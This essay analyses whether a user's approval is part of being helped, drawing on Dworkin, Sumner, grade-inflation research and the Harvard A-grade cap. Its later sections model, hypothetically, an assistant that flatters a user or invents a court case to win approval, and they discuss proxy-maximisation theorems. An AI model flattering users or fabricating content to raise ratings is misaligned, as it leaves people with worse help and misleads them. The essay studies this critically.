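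*Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (Wilkinson, 2003) is the most thorough attack on the constraint and makes three objections. Wilkinson argues that, when people make certain important mistakes, the constraint is either impossible to believe or permits more paternalism than Dworkin would accept. For example, a man might reject a medicine because he believes it is poison. If his rejection means that the medicine can do him no good, the constraint is impossible to believe. If the constraint ignores rejections that rest on factual errors, it gives no protection from paternalism to the many people whose way of life rests on such an error.

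Wilkinson also argues that nobody can interpret the constraint sensibly when people change their minds about the value of their lives. He cites Derek Parfit's example of poets whose judgement of their own work gets worse as they age. Such a poet might be proud of her poems at thirty and dismiss them at seventy. If the latest opinion counts, her worsening judgement makes her youth less valuable in retrospect. If the opinion at the time counts, someone who hated his piano lessons but is now grateful for them did not benefit from them. If an opinion at any time is enough, a government is allowed to force people into anything they will eventually approve of.

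Dworkin did allow for the piano lessons. He accepts brief compulsion when the person is expected to endorse it later, provided that the endorsement is genuine. It isn't genuine if someone has hypnotised, brainwashed or frightened the person into it. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) calls his limits on later endorsement arbitrary. It adds that Dworkin concentrates on profound convictions, when people often hold fairly unreflective ones, which the law inevitably helps to shape.

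Wilkinson's last objection is to Dworkin's appeal to integrity, the value of living by one's own convictions. Other people's actions cannot directly damage a person's integrity in the ordinary sense. A man whom soldiers march into church has not betrayed his atheism. Dworkin's own example of a Jehovah's Witness also supports the objection. The Witness believes that blood transfusions are wrong but asks for one when his life is in danger, and Dworkin thinks his right to choose entitles him to it. Respecting that choice means helping him act against his convictions, so respecting a person's freedom of choice does not always protect their integrity.

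People can oppose paternalism without holding the condition view. A doctor should not vaccinate a competent adult by force, but the reason may be that the patient's body is his own. The vaccine would protect him equally well with or without his consent. His consent matters because it gives the doctor permission, not because it is part of the benefit.

The condition view therefore fails as a general account of help. It does much better with goods that a person has to take part in than with goods like a vaccine, which works even on people who ignore it. The misanthrope is a persuasive example because love requires taking part, and he can receive little of it if he shuts himself off.

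### Satisfaction, enjoyment and being cared for

The philosopher Wayne Sumner gives approval a larger role than Dworkin does. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that a person's welfare consists in being satisfied with her life, as long as that satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Satisfaction includes both feeling good about her life and judging that it meets her own standards. A woman whose partner is secretly unfaithful may feel satisfied, but she may no longer endorse those years of her life when she finds out. Sumner lets her decide how much the discovery matters. If she would have been just as satisfied had she known, her ignorance does not reduce her welfare.

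Sumner can explain the vaccinated baby, because he treats the vaccine as a cause of welfare rather than a part of it. The vaccine lets the baby live to become a person who is satisfied. The same goes for the tenant's deposit. A contented person with very low standards is harder for him to explain, so he also requires autonomy, which means that her standards must be her own.

*Hybrid* theories hold that a person's welfare consists in enjoying things that are worth having. Parfit suggested such a theory in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Robert Adams and Shelly Kagan later defended versions of it. On these theories, a person gains little from knowledge or love they don't enjoy, or from enjoying something worthless. Wilkinson lists Parfit, James Griffin, Joseph Raz and Sumner as roughly holding that wanting or enjoying a thing is necessary, but not sufficient, for it to contribute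 to a person's well-being.

Hybrid theories explain well why the misanthrope gains so little. But a strict version implies that a depressed scientist gains nothing from discoveries she takes no joy in, and that a man gains nothing from watching a dreadful television series he loves. Most people would say that each gains something, and the additive view allows that. Worth and enjoyment each seem to count for something alone and for much more together.

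In *Caring* (1984), the American philosopher Nel Noddings makes the related argument that one person's concern for another is not enough to make a caring relation. The person cared for also has to receive the care, which they can do without giving thanks. A baby who wriggles with pleasure at being bathed has responded, and so has a pupil who pursues his own project with energy. Noddings later applied the idea to schools in which conscientious teachers work hard and their pupils complain that nobody cares about them. On her account, the pupils are right that something is missing from the relation.

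But Noddings thinks care is completed when the person recognises it, which doesn't require approval. A teenager can recognise that his father is looking after him and object to every detail of it. Her claim is also about caring relations, and much help happens outside them. A plumber who fixes a boiler while the owner is at work has fully helped the owner. Her argument makes it likely that some response from the person is part of the kinds of help in which someone wants to be listened to or looked after, such as comforting, teaching or nursing.

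### From a click to being helped

Approval can mean a click, a feeling or a considered judgement, and some of these are much more plausibly part of being helped than others. The tenant's thumbs-up is *recorded approval*. *Felt approval* is her being pleased with the letter. *Informed approval* is approval she would keep after learning how the assistant produced the letter and what it led to. Each of these may be only an indicator of the next, and informed approval may be only an indicator that she was helped.

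A person may click the thumbs-up to be polite or to make the box go away, or may be very pleased and click nothing. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, gives reasons why choices are a poor guide to what people want. People may have had few options because of their circumstances, or they may be giving up one thing they value for another. Li also cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that do not fit standard models of rational preference.

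There is a mathematical difficulty as well, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss. AI researchers commonly assume that a person's choices follow the rule

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, E[U(c)] is how much the person can expect to value it, and β (beta) is how reliably she chooses what she values. If β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more consistently. The formula for predicting which of two answers a rater will prefer is the case with two options and β equal to 1.

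Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves their product unchanged, and so every predicted choice stays the same. The data therefore fit both a person who reliably picks what she values and a person who values the opposite and reliably picks wrongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a preference for simpler models does not remove this kind of ambiguity. Nobody seriously believes that users choose the opposite of what they value, but the reason lies in what people already know about one another, which no number of recorded choices would supply.

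Felt approval may be only an indicator of informed approval, the approval a person would give if they knew the relevant facts. Suppose the letter cites a court case that the assistant made up. The tenant is truly pleased with the letter today, but partly because she believes the case is real. She will not be pleased when the landlord's solicitor looks for the case and can't find it.

Learning what the letter led to can also mislead the tenant. If the advice was sound but the landlord went bankrupt the next day, she may withdraw her approval because of bad luck. That would be a mistake if she wanted the best available advice, since she got it, and learning the outcome would have made her a worse judge of it. If she wanted her money back, withdrawing her approval would be reasonable, because she didn't get it.

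Informed approval may also be only evidence of help. If she would still approve of the letter because it recovered £900, her approval mainly reflects the £900. It could be part of being helped only if it adds something to the money, for instance because the letter spoke for her in a way she is willing to stand behind. She also has to actually give it. A patient who refuses a treatment might approve if he understood it, which is a good reason to explain it to him. But until he does approve, his imagined approval is no more part of his care than the vaccinated baby's is part of hers. Approval is therefore most likely to be part of being helped when a person actually feels it and would still feel it after learning the truth, and no system stores that kind of approval directly.

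### Approval by deception and by reshaping

Most philosophers who count approval as part of welfare exclude approval gained by deceit. An embezzling accountant's clients may be very happy with him, but they approve of the honest service they think they are getting, so their approval does not apply to what he is actually doing.

A person can also come to approve of something because someone has changed her. Suppose an assistant praises everything a student writes until she no longer cares whether an argument is coherent. She is now pleased with poor essays, and learning exactly how this happened might not trouble her, because she has lost the standards she would use to object. More information therefore doesn't reveal the problem here, although it does in the embezzler's case. This is why Sumner requires autonomy as well as information, and why Dworkin does not count endorsement if it was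 obtained in a way that weakened the person's capacity to reflect on the change.

Education also changes people's standards, often without their agreement. Sládeček defends compulsory schooling partly because pupils come to understand why the things they study are valuable. He would also let a state influence what adults endorse without manipulation or deceit, so that a person could say she changed her mind because of new evidence. He contrasts girls who accept a restricted life under pressure from their community with women who choose the same life knowing the alternatives. Both groups may appear to approve equally of how they live, even though only the women could have refused.

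As Wilkinson notes, Sumner thinks that genuine endorsement can follow even indoctrination. Someone raised in a strict sect, for example, may examine its teachings at forty and keep them. Whether a person can now examine her standards, and could give them up if she found them wanting, is a better test than how she came by them. The student who has stopped caring about arguments probably can't do this. Some cases will remain unclear, which gives some force to the charge that Dworkin's limits are arbitrary.

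Someone who thinks felt comfort is what matters will not be persuaded by this. A woman with dementia asks every evening for her husband, who died years ago. A nurse tells her he is on his way, and she settles down. If the nurse told her the truth, she would grieve as if for the first time and then forget. The lie does seem to help her. The defender of comfort will say that deceit is usually wrong because it breaks trust and people tend to find out, but that neither fact makes the comfort less real.

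The usual answer relies on Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) about an experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many readers say they would refuse to be connected for life. This is usually taken to show that they care about more than how things feel, but they may simply dislike giving up the life they have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half said they would stay.

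Part of this dispute is about whether comfort counts as a benefit or as a form of approval. If the woman's calm is a benefit, like relief from pain, then we can say the nurse helped her without counting her approval of the nurse. Flattery likewise gives a user a pleasant few minutes, and a defender of felt comfort is right to count that as a benefit. But if the user's essay is bad and she wanted to know whether it was, the feedback is no better because she approves of an essay she wrongly believes is good.

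### How the share varies with the task

A joke is meant almost entirely to amuse, so one that nobody finds funny has failed. But people sometimes laugh out of politeness, so recorded approval can mislead even here. Gifts are similar, though they can also be useful in other ways. A scarf that the recipient dislikes is a poor present, even though it will keep her warm.

Approval is a smaller part of being helped when the help is advice. Someone deciding whether to leave a job needs to know what her pension would be, and her opinion doesn't change the figure. She also needs advice that takes her own aims seriously, and she has a great deal of authority about whether it does. If she understands the advice and finds it irrelevant to what she cares about, and would still find it so if she knew all the facts, then the adviser has not fully helped her.

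Approval is almost no part of being helped with arithmetic. Seventeen times twenty-four is 408, and a user who would prefer another number is no better helped by getting it. Similarly, a doctor may serve a patient very well by telling her she has diabetes, even if she hates hearing it. But she can settle whether the doctor told her in a way she could bear and follow, so her approval may be part of good care, though not of a correct diagnosis.

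Many requests, like the tenant's letter, mix these, so a single rating of the whole letter does not show which part she approved of.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preference-based training partly on these grounds. They call a group of common assumptions in AI research "preferentist", including that preferences adequately represent human values and that an AI system serves a person by satisfying her preferences as far as possible. They argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, using concepts such as honesty or cruelty, which both describe and judge. A preference for one answer over another leaves all of that out. Some values may also have no common scale, so a person may have no fixed rate for trading, say, frankness for kindness. Her preferences also change over time and between settings, so "satisfy her preferences" is not a definite instruction for an assistant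 that deals with every part of her life.

They propose that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. They present this as a research programme and do not claim to offer a decisive argument for any single thesis. Their case is a reason not to treat approval as the foundation of help. It does not show that approval adds nothing, because an assistant that meets this standard would presumably care whether the tenant could sign the letter willingly. They also want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate and agree on the standard. That agreement is also a kind of approval, though of the standard rather than of any particular answer.

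## Are grades part of what a credential is for?

Approval is hard to classify largely because nobody has written down what being helped consists of. For degrees, university rules list the courses a student has to pass and usually set a minimum average, so a passing grade is part of earning a degree. But few people want a degree just to have one, and the people with a stake in a grade want different things from it.

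### Four parties to a grade

The *student* wants the degree, usually for the job or further study it may lead to. Passing is part of that goal. A high grade is part of it only where a rule requires one, as when a law school won't consider anyone below a certain average. Otherwise a high grade is a way of impressing people, although some students come to value high grades for their own sake. If she also wants to understand chemistry, her chemistry grade only indicates whether she understands it.

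A teacher wants students to learn, and a grade is evidence of whether they have. But the prospect of a B may get a student to study, so a grade can also help cause that learning. A teacher who gives Bs too freely may therefore remove a reason to work as well as make grades less reliable evidence of learning.

The university wants to certify people who have met its standard. Passing is part of that goal, because it is one of the things that make someone a graduate, and it is also evidence that she knows what graduates are supposed to know. A pass, like a ruling by Hart's scorer, counts even when the examiner made a mistake.

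*Employers* want ability, so for them a grade is only an indicator of it. The main exceptions are jobs that the law reserves for people with a qualification. For example, a hospital can't employ a surgeon who never qualified, however good she is.

Students want degrees largely because employers pay graduates more, and employers have a reason to do so only while graduates tend to be better than other applicants. A university sets the rules for who graduates, so it can make anyone a graduate by lowering the pass mark, but it can't make employers value graduates by changing its rules.

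This gives teachers a reason to be generous. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Landaud and colleagues (2024) in which students who received higher averages by chance benefited in the long term. A teacher who raises one student's mark may be doing her a favour, while making everybody else's marks slightly less informative. That harm is harder to see than the favour because it is spread over thousands of people.

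### Why employers pay for degrees

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree can raise people's pay even if it teaches them nothing, as long as earning it takes less money or effort for people who will be better at the job.

Suppose half of all applicants will produce £300,000 worth of work over their first ten years, and the other half £200,000. Employers can't tell them apart, so without degrees they pay everyone the average, £250,000. Now suppose a university offers a degree that teaches nothing useful. It costs an abler applicant £60,000 in fees, lost wages and effort, and a less able one £120,000, because he has to work much harder to pass. Employers expect graduates to come from the abler half, so they pay graduates £300,000 and everyone else £200,000. The extra £100,000 is more than the degree costs an abler applicant but less than it costs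 a less able one. Only the abler half enrol, as employers expected.

The degree benefits each person who takes it but is wasteful overall. Abler applicants keep £240,000 after paying for it, £10,000 less than if degrees did not exist. But if one of them skipped it, employers would take her for one of the less able and pay her £200,000. *Signaling and Optimal Sorting* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's answer to the charge that such education is wasteful: "It permits the sorting." Finding out who the abler people are may be worth a good deal if they produce far more in some jobs than in others. The paper also argues that people of fairly low ability may over-invest in education to distinguish themselves from those with even less.

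The rival view, which economists associate with Gary Becker, is that schooling builds skill. An engineering graduate earns more because she can design a bridge, and she could still design one if the university lost her records. The two views can both be partly true, and on both a grade is only an indicator for the employer. But society loses more from uninformative grades if schooling mainly signals ability that people already had, because the degree has then lost most of its purpose. If schooling mainly builds skill, graduates still have that skill for employers to discover.

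### What is the piece of paper worth?

Both views predict that graduates earn more than other people, so that fact alone can't decide between them. Economists have looked instead at what happens to pay in the year when people finish. *The Present Value of a Sheepskin*, an essay on this evidence, starts from the usual assumption that every year of schooling raises earnings by the same percentage:

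log(earnings) = a + b × (years of education).

If b is 0.06, each year adds about 6 per cent, so the last year of a degree should add about as much as the year before it. But according to the essay, the typical year pays very little, and most of the reward comes from finishing. Economists call this the *sheepskin effect*, after the material once used for diplomas, and usually take it as evidence of signalling.

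That inference isn't secure, because people who finish differ from people who drop out, and may have the persistence that employers want whether or not they get a certificate. Completing a course could also affect skill. Martorell and Clark's "The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma" compares an academic programme to a car, which is barely drivable without all four tyres. Three years of high school may be worth much less than three quarters of what four years are worth.

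The study discussed in that essay, *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Martorell and Clark, 2010), avoids both problems. It compares students in Florida and Texas who barely passed the exit exam required for a high school diploma with students who barely failed it. The two groups had nearly the same scores and, on average, should have been equally able, but only one had the diploma. The published version (Clark and Martorell, 2014) calls a diploma "essentially a piece of paper", which can't make anyone better at a job, so any jump in pay at the pass mark must come from what employers infer from the diploma.

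They linked the school records to official earnings data. *School qualifications* (Clark, 2010) describes the analysis, which concentrated on students who took the exam at the end of their last school year, having already failed it at least once, and followed their earnings for six years. Clark found that the diploma premium was "at best, small". The data for each state ruled out a premium of 8 per cent or more, and the combined data for the two states ruled out anything above 5 or 6 per cent. A premium within those limits could still be large enough for a worker to notice, but the limits exclude the earlier estimates, which came from comparing people with and without diplomas and adjusting for their other differences.

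This is good evidence against a large signalling effect at the bottom of the high school range, but much weaker evidence about degrees. Employers may never ask a twenty-year-old warehouse worker for his diploma, while a bank may sort applicants by university before reading anything else. The study does show how much the student's goal can differ from the employer's. A student who barely passes has met every requirement for graduating from high school, but employers pay her hardly any more for it.

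### More degrees for the same exam scores

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell accepted that achievement tests can be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence. He warned that when test scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and the teaching itself suffers. The loss of information and the loss of learning can each happen without the other. Drilling pupils in exam tricks may cause both. A lecturer who secretly adds ten marks to every script spoils the information, but the students learn just as much if nobody finds out until the course is over.

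Grade inflation is a rise in grades without a matching rise in the quality of the work. Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) came to it in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* while trying to explain why the share of American students who finished college rose after falling in the 1970s and 1980s. Among full-time students, 52.0 per cent of those who started in 1991 graduated within six years, compared with 59.7 per cent of those who started in 2010. Yet most of the changes likely to affect completion should have lowered it. More school-leavers were going to college, with no better test scores than before, and students were studying less and working more in paid jobs.

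The researchers compared national surveys of students from the high school classes of 1992 and 2004. The eight-year college completion rate rose by 3.77 percentage points, from 48.7 to 52.5 per cent. Average first-year grades rose from 2.44 to 2.65, on a scale where an A is 4 and a C is 2. The researchers then calculated how many of the 2004 group would have graduated if their first-year grades had stayed at the 1992 group's level. The change in grades accounted for 3.57 points of the increase, or 95 per cent.

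That calculation is an accounting exercise, and the researchers don't present it as proof that higher grades caused the extra degrees. But higher grades could have caused them by saving some students from dismissal. Universities generally dismiss students whose average stays below a threshold, typically 2.0, and 11 per cent more students were above that threshold in the later survey.

Denning and colleagues tested the natural defence of higher grades, that they reflect better work, at a public liberal arts college where all first-year students took two science courses. From 2001 to 2012, nine of the twelve final exams in each course were identical to one from another year, and machines or teams of teachers marked them. Students with the same score on the same exam received higher course grades in later years, by about 0.06 of a grade point a year. At a steady pace, that would be roughly two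 thirds of a grade point over the period.

A weaker version of the defence is still possible. The final exam counted for only 20 to 26 per cent of the course grade, so students might have improved at laboratory reports or homework. But they would have had to do so without improving their exam scores, at a time when students nationally were studying less. The exam evidence also comes from only one college, although the researchers found rising grades at nine large public universities, even among students with the same admission test scores taking the same courses.

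So grades failed as information here, because the same grade came to stand for less learning. The exam comparison shows only that students' grades rose faster than their learning, not that they learned less than before. And a student who stayed above 2.0 because of easier grading, and went on to graduate, has a real degree. Denning and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, partly because employers' demand for graduates was growing and easier standards may have helped to meet it.

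### Lenient teachers and later earnings

To find out whether easy grading also makes students learn less, we need to estimate how much the same students would have learned under a stricter teacher. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues studied this with records from 868,217 high school students in Los Angeles and a second set from Maryland, where they could follow people into college and work. They predicted each teacher's students' grades from test scores, earlier grades, absences and other data, and counted a teacher as lenient if the actual grades were consistently higher. They estimated a teacher's leniency in any given year from that teacher's other years, to avoid mistaking an unusually good class for lenient grading.

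They also separated two kinds of leniency. A teacher with high *mean* grade inflation gives higher grades in general, while one with high *passing* grade inflation is especially reluctant to fail students. This division falls close to the line between indicator and constituent. In high school, passing a course earns the credit a student needs for a diploma. Getting an A instead of a B earns no extra credit, and the higher grade mostly serves as evidence and encouragement.

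Mean inflation and passing inflation had different effects. The study measured both in standard deviations, a unit for how much teachers typically vary. In Los Angeles, having maths and English teachers one standard deviation higher in mean inflation lowered students' test scores the following year by 0.024 standard deviations in maths and 0.021 in English. These students were also 0.8 percentage points less likely to finish high school within five years. In Maryland, the effects on test scores and graduation were smaller, but students were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be in college a year after high school and earned $56 to $145 less a year over the next six years. Passing inflation had no effect on later test scores. It made students less likely to repeat a year and more likely to graduate from high school, by 0.5 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.2 in Maryland.

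According to the paper, a teacher whose mean grade inflation is one standard deviation higher reduces students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year of teaching. That is roughly $2,300 for each of about 92 students, and it assumes that the percentage loss in the first six years lasts for a whole career.

These students were not randomly assigned to teachers, so the comparison is only as reliable as its controls. The researchers controlled for how much each teacher usually raised test scores, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that lenient graders are just worse teachers. They also checked the leniency measure against data they had left out of it, such as test results from two years earlier, and found almost no bias. They cite a study by Insler and colleagues (2021) at the US Naval Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random. There too, students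 of lenient graders tended to do worse in later courses.

These results are also evidence against the claim that higher grades reflect better work. A teacher might look lenient because she teaches things that tests miss, such as how to work in a group. If so, her students should do better later, but on average the students of lenient teachers did worse.

Mean inflation is therefore a fairly clear Goodhart failure for a teacher who wants students to learn, because she raises their grades and they learn less than they would have under ordinary marking. Passing inflation is harder to call a failure. The student gets the credit and sometimes a diploma she would otherwise have missed, with no measurable loss of learning. But it shifted some students from four-year colleges to two-year ones and reduced the number who completed a bachelor's degree. Its small benefit to earnings was statistically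 clear only for the first three years after high school. The researchers suggest that employers rely on the diploma at first and then find out for themselves what a worker can do.

### Harvard's limit on A grades

At Harvard, the best-known recent case, grades have little room left to rise. In an October 2025 report, Amanda Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, found that A's made up 24 per cent of grades in 2005, 40 per cent in 2015 and 60 per cent in 2025 (The Straits Times, *Harvard faculty take aim at grade inflation by capping ‘A’ grades*). She warned that students were choosing only courses where they expected to excel, and that this was "damaging the academic culture". *I Voted for the Cap on A’s* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share of A's in philosophy courses rose from 30 per cent in 2015–16 to 66 per cent ten years later.

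If all grades rose by the same amount, employers could adjust for it, but they can't once many students get the top grade. Suppose, for simplicity, that grades in a large course rank students perfectly. When 24 per cent of students get an A, about 42 per cent of those A students are in the top tenth of the class. When 60 per cent get an A, only about 17 per cent are. Not getting an A also becomes more damaging, because the proportion of students without one who are in the bottom quarter rises from about 33 per cent to about 63. Students therefore have a lot to lose by doing slightly less well, even when doing well no longer makes them stand out. Joshua Greene, a psychologist who helped to draft Harvard's reform, spoke of "the tyranny of the perfect transcript", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *At Harvard University, earning straight A's is about to get harder* (2026).

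This arithmetic holds even if every A is deserved. Harvard students may well be doing better work than they did in 2005, and several told the student newspaper that Claybaugh's report misrepresented their experience. The report pointed to other causes, which Reason's *60% of Harvard Grades Were A's in 2025* (2026) lists as professors' reluctance to seem more demanding than their colleagues, pressure to support struggling students, and a move from high-stakes exams to smaller assignments that are hard to tell apart. Whatever the cause, grades no longer distinguish among students at the top of the scale. Learning has plausibly suffered too, but a rising share of A's can't show that.

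In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted by 458 to 201 to limit A's in each course to 20 per cent of students plus four. The limit doesn't apply to A-minuses. A separate proposal to let courses opt out failed by 364 to 292, according to CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*. The faculty also voted by 498 to 157 to award internal honours by average percentile rank, as Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports. The extra four A's greatly raise the share allowed in small courses. A seminar of ten can award six A's, while a lecture course of 400 can award 84, or 21 per cent. At a meeting recorded in Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)*, supporters said that A's would make up about 35 per cent of grades overall, much as in 2011.

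They also explained why they wanted a rule rather than another appeal for restraint. A junior lecturer who marks strictly while her colleagues don't will be the only one to suffer for it, and the psychologist Steven Pinker says that professors who kept their standards saw enrolments collapse. A cap removes that problem within one university but not between universities. Princeton limited A grades to 35 per cent in 2004 and dropped the policy ten years later, after critics said it put students at a disadvantage when applying for jobs and graduate school. By 2024–25, 66.7 per cent of grades there were in the A range.

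Harvard's cap takes effect in autumn 2027, though Claybaugh has urged the faculty to follow it a year early. In October 2026, The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026) reported that music and other performance courses were adopting more concrete criteria or considering giving up letter grades. The Crimson editorial board's *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) objected that a common standard is not the same as a common distribution. In Mathematics 55, a famously hard course that only very well-prepared students take, the cap makes students who may all have mastered the material compete for a limited number of A's.

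The editorial is right that the cap has a real cost, which is that an A becomes mainly evidence of a student's rank in her class rather than of what she can do, as it would be under a fixed standard. If next year's whole class is better, the share of A's can't rise to reflect it. Employers choosing among this year's graduates may prefer to know the rank, but a student who wants to know whether she has understood the course needs the fixed standard. The cap may also not improve learning, and might even harm it by discouraging students from helping one another. Furman and Laibson, in *60 Percent of Grades at Harvard Were A’s. Enough Is Enough*, support the cap but call improving the education itself "the hard part". The evidence that strict grading makes students learn more mostly concerns individual high school teachers, and Denning, Nesbit and colleagues leave open whether a university-wide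 policy would work the same way.

### When everyone has the degree

In Spence's model, a credential that becomes easy to get can stop distinguishing abler applicants from less able ones. If the university in the invented example relaxes its standards until the degree costs an abler applicant £20,000 and a less able one £40,000, everybody enrols while graduate pay is still £300,000. Employers then find that graduates are no better than average and cut graduate pay to £250,000, but still assume that anyone without a degree is less able.

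| Situation | An abler person keeps | A less able person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No degrees | £250,000 | £250,000 |
| Hard degree, which only the abler half take | £240,000 | £200,000 |
| Easy degree, which everyone takes | £230,000 | £210,000 |

With the easy degree, every student gets what the rules define as success, so having it distinguishes none of them. Abler people still have to enrol, because one who refused would earn £200,000 and be £30,000 worse off than with the degree. Relaxing the standard does help the less able, but the degree is now worth having only because everyone else has one.

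Some of the value of a grade or credential doesn't depend on how many other people have it. If a mark shows a student that she has finally understood calculus, both the mark and the understanding are worth as much to her when the whole class has understood it too. A medical licence keeps its legal force however many doctors there are. Only the advantage over other people disappears as more of them earn the same credential, but that advantage is the main reason many students want a degree.

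Approval, unlike a grade, doesn't lose its value when everyone else has it too. If being glad of a letter is part of being helped with it, a tenant loses nothing when her neighbour is equally glad of his. Published ratings are more like grades, because people use them to choose between things. When nearly every restaurant in a town has five stars, the stars do little to help someone choose where to have dinner, though the people who enjoyed their meals enjoyed them just as much.

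## Can maximising one part of a goal damage the whole?

Grades are mostly evidence of learning, so a lenient teacher's extra A's achieve little, but higher approval may achieve something in itself. Maximising it still damages the whole goal if the loss to the rest of the goal is larger than that gain.

A few formulas make this exact. Let G be the developer's goal, which is that a user is helped. Let A be the approval she feels and B the benefit she gets. The three views of approval then become:

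- Evidence view: G = B.
- Additive view: G = wA + (1 − w)B, where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of approval in being helped.
- Condition view: G = A × B, if benefit counts to the degree that she approves. If benefit counts only once her approval reaches a threshold, G = B from the threshold upwards and G = 0 below it.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose an assistant has 10 units of effort to put into the tenant's letter. It puts b units into substance, such as getting the notice period right, and p units into flattering her. Only substance benefits her, so her benefit is B = b. Both win her approval, but a unit of flattery wins twice as much as a unit of substance, so her approval is A = b + 2p. An assistant that maximises approval alone will put all 10 units into flattery.

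The table shows how well she is helped under four ways of splitting the effort. The product form uses different units from the others, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

| View | All substance (A = 10, B = 10) | 8 substance, 2 flattery (A = 12, B = 8) | 5 and 5 (A = 15, B = 5) | All flattery (A = 20, B = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Additive, w = 0.3 | 10 | 9.2 | 8 | 6 |
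| Additive, w = 0.7 | 10 | 10.8 | 12 | 14 |
| Condition, product | 100 | 96 | 75 | 0 |
| Condition, threshold of 12 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Moving all the effort to flattery doubles approval from 10 to 20. On the evidence view, this destroys all the help's value. On the additive view with w = 0.3, G falls from 10 to 6, because the tenant's gain of 10 points of approval adds 3 to G and her loss of 10 points of benefit subtracts 7. So this is a Goodhart failure even though approval is part of the goal and she got more of it.

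With any other weight, the additive formula works out as

G = 10 − (1 − 2w)p.

If w is below 0.5, every unit of flattery lowers G, and if w is above 0.5, every unit raises it. At w = 0.7 the all-flattery letter is the best one available, with a G of 14, so there is no failure. The threshold is 0.5 because moving a unit of effort to flattery adds one point of approval and removes one point of benefit. If flattery earned three times as much approval per unit of effort as substance, each move would add two points of approval, and the threshold would drop to one third. Predicting a failure therefore requires knowing both how large a part of the goal approval is and how much approval the assistant can gain per unit of effort spent on something other than substance.

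The result for high w also assumes that approval won by flattery counts. Suppose instead that only informed approval counts, and that the tenant would withdraw all the approval won by flattery if she learned about it. Then A equals b, the additive formula gives G = b whatever w is, and each unit of flattery lowers G by a full point. Someone who thinks approval makes up most of being helped can still object to flattery for this reason.

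On the product form, G = (10 + p)(10 − p) = 100 − p². The first unit of flattery lowers G by 1 point and the tenth lowers it by 19. A developer who tried a single unit would see approval rise by 10 per cent and help fall by 1 per cent, and might reasonably conclude that a little more would do no harm. Pure substance isn't always best on the product form. If flattery won approval three times as fast as substance, the best split would be 7.5 units of substance and 2.5 of flattery, which would raise G to 112.5.

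In the threshold form, benefit counts only when A is at least 12. A letter that is all substance has an A of 10, so the tenant won't use it and gets no benefit. The best split is b = 8 and p = 2, which just reaches the threshold. An assistant that refused to put any effort into approval, because approval is only a proxy, would help her no more than one that only flattered her. The 2 units spent on approval needn't be flattery. They might go into a tone she is comfortable with or an explanation she can follow, and she wouldn't mind learning that the assistant had done either.

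### When the parts compete for the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this trade-off. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so past a certain point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. The person asks a robot to improve the world but can describe only some of the attributes. The robot then maximises a proxy that depends only on those attributes.

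Everything in their model's proxy is a real part of the goal, so the harm comes from what the proxy leaves out. The money-supply case is different because companies could raise M3 without any effect on spending.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. The goal is the sum of the scores on these four attributes, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being very hard, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that no score can fall below zero. The best possible system scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. The system that maximises the proxy scores about 7.1 on both revenue and engagement quality and zero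 on the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled.

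The tenant's letter fits this model. Because B = b and A = b + 2p, using all 10 units of effort makes A + B = 20, so any gain in approval is an equal loss in benefit. The assistant's proxy contains only approval, so maximising it reduces benefit to zero. The model does not cover the evidence view, because there approval is not one of the things the person cares about.

As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, the first theorem doesn't show that the outcome is bad. An omitted attribute may matter so little that sacrificing it is right, just as it is right to sacrifice benefit in the example when w is 0.7. Their second theorem gives conditions under which harm is certain. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage. When both conditions hold, maximising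 any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

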